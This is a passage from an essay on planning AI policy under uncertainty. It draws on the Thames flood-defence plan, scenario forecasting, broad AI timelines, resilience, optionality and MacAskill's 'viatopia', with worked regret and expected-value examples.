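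Leaving out one possible future can change the decision. Suppose AI arrives soon, and the government has built a powerful agency to prepare for it, but people take control of the agency and misuse it. The loss is then 90 with full preparation, 60 with waiting and 50 with staged preparation. A planner who wants to minimise her worst loss would now prepare in stages, but she would have prepared fully if she had missed this scenario. Testing thousands of cases doesn't protect against such omissions if every case comes from the same few ideas. It helps to invite people who expect the plan to fail, and to favour measures that work whatever goes wrong, such as backup power for hospitals.

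### Triggers and lead times

London's flood defences show how a plan with triggers works over decades. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes a plan, first published in 2012, that protects 1.42 million people. The plan has several sequences of measures, called pathways, for different rates of sea-level rise, and rules for switching between them. It assumes a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can cope with up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

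The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often it has to close the Thames Barrier. It can safely close the barrier only about 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. It checks the indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency keeps the planned height of the walls but sets an earlier deadline for building them.

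Sea level in the Thames Estuary rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. In its first full review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on replacing the barrier from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). It kept every option for the barrier open until then.

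The new barrier or its substitute has to be working by 2070, so the agency will decide thirty years before it needs the result. A trigger for AI must also leave time to act. Suppose legislators want a law in force by the time AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours, and that passing it takes two years. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, they have to start when the horizon reaches about 185 hours. If it doubles every four months, they have to start at 31 hours, when the danger will seem much further away.

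The Thames is also easier to monitor. At its recent rate, the sea rises about seven centimetres in twenty years, and tide gauges measure it well. AI changes much faster and the measurements are poor, so a trigger may come too late or not at all. In the invented example, staged preparation costs 40 if AI arrives soon, but only if the trigger works. Suppose that a failed trigger would be as bad as waiting, which costs 100, and that it has a chance q of failing. The average loss in that future is then

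40 + 60q.

If q is above one in six, a planner who wants to minimise worst-case regret should prepare fully after all. A planner who minimises expected loss, and assigns the three futures probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, should still prepare in stages unless q is above one half. Better monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve long-range forecasts.

### Forecasts as scenarios

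Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts as scenarios, as defence planners do. Those planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and would be hard to handle. In the experience of Sarma and colleagues, preparing for hard scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

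They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a minister who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether her policy would change that chance.

Their advice on triggers is to match them to the field:

- **Security** measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
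- **Research and infrastructure** should receive steady support whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and starting is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can respond to job losses and falling wages when they appear.

The last of these is riskier than it looks because governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build these systems before they are needed. They accept that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, there might be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

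They suggest rethinking a plan when, for example, AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tripwires that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, argue about what crossing it means, and cannot foresee what response will suit the circumstances.

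Later events have supported the warning. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath as a test on which AI was still well below experts, and by September AI could solve nearly all of it. Redwood Research's reports of AI finishing months' worth of easily checked programming suggest that the software trigger may have been reached too. A government that had tied a fixed response to either would have had to act within months, based on a measure that may be only weakly related to danger.

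Without some commitment, though, a trigger may lead only to more discussion. Anthropic changed what its thresholds required before it reached the one for AI research. A government could make the less burdensome parts of the response automatic and leave the rest to judgement. For example, a company that crossed a threshold might have to admit outside testers within a month, while a ban on releasing the model would still need a decision.

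None of this helps much if transformative AI arrives within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would then be unfinished, and they advise governments to put quick measures first. That is sensible, but it changes which measures are worth choosing. A new regulator that needs three years to hire its staff won't help if transformative AI arrives in 2027, even if it would work well in other scenarios. Rules for reporting incidents, or an agreement among the few people who run the leading companies, could still be in place in time.

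### Early and late arrival

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should stop arguing about whether AI timelines are short or long. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. Even forecasters known for short timelines have broad ranges. As Ord reads it, one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts for AI that matches top experts implied a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

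Ord rejects two common reactions to this uncertainty. The first is to pick whichever date is convenient, since experts consider it credible. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't clear until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be left.

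He recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of advanced AI, with somewhat more effort on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival. AI safety specialists may focus on it too much and neglect work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

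Ord's example is a book that needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book's expected value is 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. The book is still a better choice than a project that has its effect immediately if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. Someone who gave AI an even chance of arriving first would need the book to do more than twice as much good as the immediate project. Planning with broad timelines therefore still requires probabilities, and people whose probabilities differ should choose different projects.

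Plans for a late arrival also have to allow for changes in the world before then. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may be in the lead, and US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. He would put less effort into plans that depend on who is in power now.

Some preparations for the early arrival of advanced AI conflict with preparations for its late arrival. A community can fund both a crash project and a new research field, but both plans depend on the same reputation. A loud public warning that AI will transform the world by 2028 may be valuable if it is true, but if it is false, the people who gave it may be ignored in 2035.

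### Resilience and its price

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They reject policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Like the economist Frank Knight, they think measurable odds come from past records or from calculation. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can use neither, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

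*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. It argues that three kinds of policy will help however AI develops. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third provides direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Someone who disagrees with the paper about AI can still accept much of this. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology*, for example, rejects the paper's premise but allows that its policy conclusions may be correct.

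Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth kind of policy is a gamble. It includes encouraging competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. They think this would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but admit it might make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would have the opposite advantages and risks, so a compromise would not satisfy both sides. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course. But preferring openness for now still means judging, with or without a number, that the danger from superintelligence is probably fairly small or fairly distant.

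*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that restrictions on AI would gain only a few months because open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences elsewhere. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would also stop terrorists who don't use AI. But they admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government has done little about it so far. A few months could also be valuable to a hospital repairing its computer systems, so restriction and resilience can sometimes work together.

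Others want governments to build up their powers before using them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation now but start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and passing flexible laws, all of which take years. They support almost unlimited spending on these measures, arguing that even if one has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay the cost many times over.

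This argument would support nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, and it doesn't help a government choose between two of them. If one use of $1 billion has a 5 percent chance of preventing a disaster and another has a 10 percent chance, spending the money on the first is a mistake, however large the disaster. Even a policy that helps in every future can be the wrong choice if another would help more, because skilled officials and political attention are limited even when money isn't. Sarma and colleagues also warn that hasty regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody will be able to count the research that was lost. Winter and Bullock do worry about harm to innovation, which is a good reason to begin with testing and expertise, since these restrict companies least.

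### Keeping good futures within reach

Most of this advice is about avoiding disaster. The philosopher William MacAskill also wants people to have something to aim for. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People can aim for viatopia without knowing the final destination, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

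MacAskill distrusts attempts to design an ideal society, because later generations have found most past designs appalling. He also thinks it is not enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper recommended and called piecemeal engineering, because superintelligence may bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to decide which comes first. He suggests aiming for things that would help a society whatever it wanted, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also suggests that society make decisions in ways that let better arguments win.

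His formal definition is looser than this list. It requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 50% chance of reaching that outcome and a 50% chance of going extinct qualifies as a viatopia, although few people would call it a safe place to stop and think. His earlier description in *Why viatopia is important* includes very low existential risk and is the better guide. Applying the formal definition would also require estimating the value of the whole future, which the cluelessness Greaves describes makes very hard.

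A reader of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked when MacAskill's approach and piecemeal engineering would lead to different actions. One possible case from the essay is the choice between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer. Someone tackling the most urgent problem might speed up. But MacAskill's list includes both wealth and low risk, and he doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other. The same reader suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route. Another replied that even a perfectly efficient market can leave billions of people in poverty unless governments redistribute wealth.

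Keeping options open is most useful when a choice is irreversible. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, and humanity may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. These choices are also hard to hedge, since half-measures may have the same result as going ahead. Suppose building superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of a result worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of one worth −300. Building it now has an expected value of 20. If people could learn which result to expect from a delay that lowered the value by 5 in either case, they could go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 75. If they learned nothing from the delay, the expected value would fall to 15.

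Irving expects the decisive evidence to come too late, and a rival might build the system during the delay. If either is true, waiting gains little, and people have to decide whether to build based on their current estimates of the risk. In this example, building is worth 20 if the chance of disaster is 20 percent and −20 if it is 30 percent. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by much more than those 10 percentage points.
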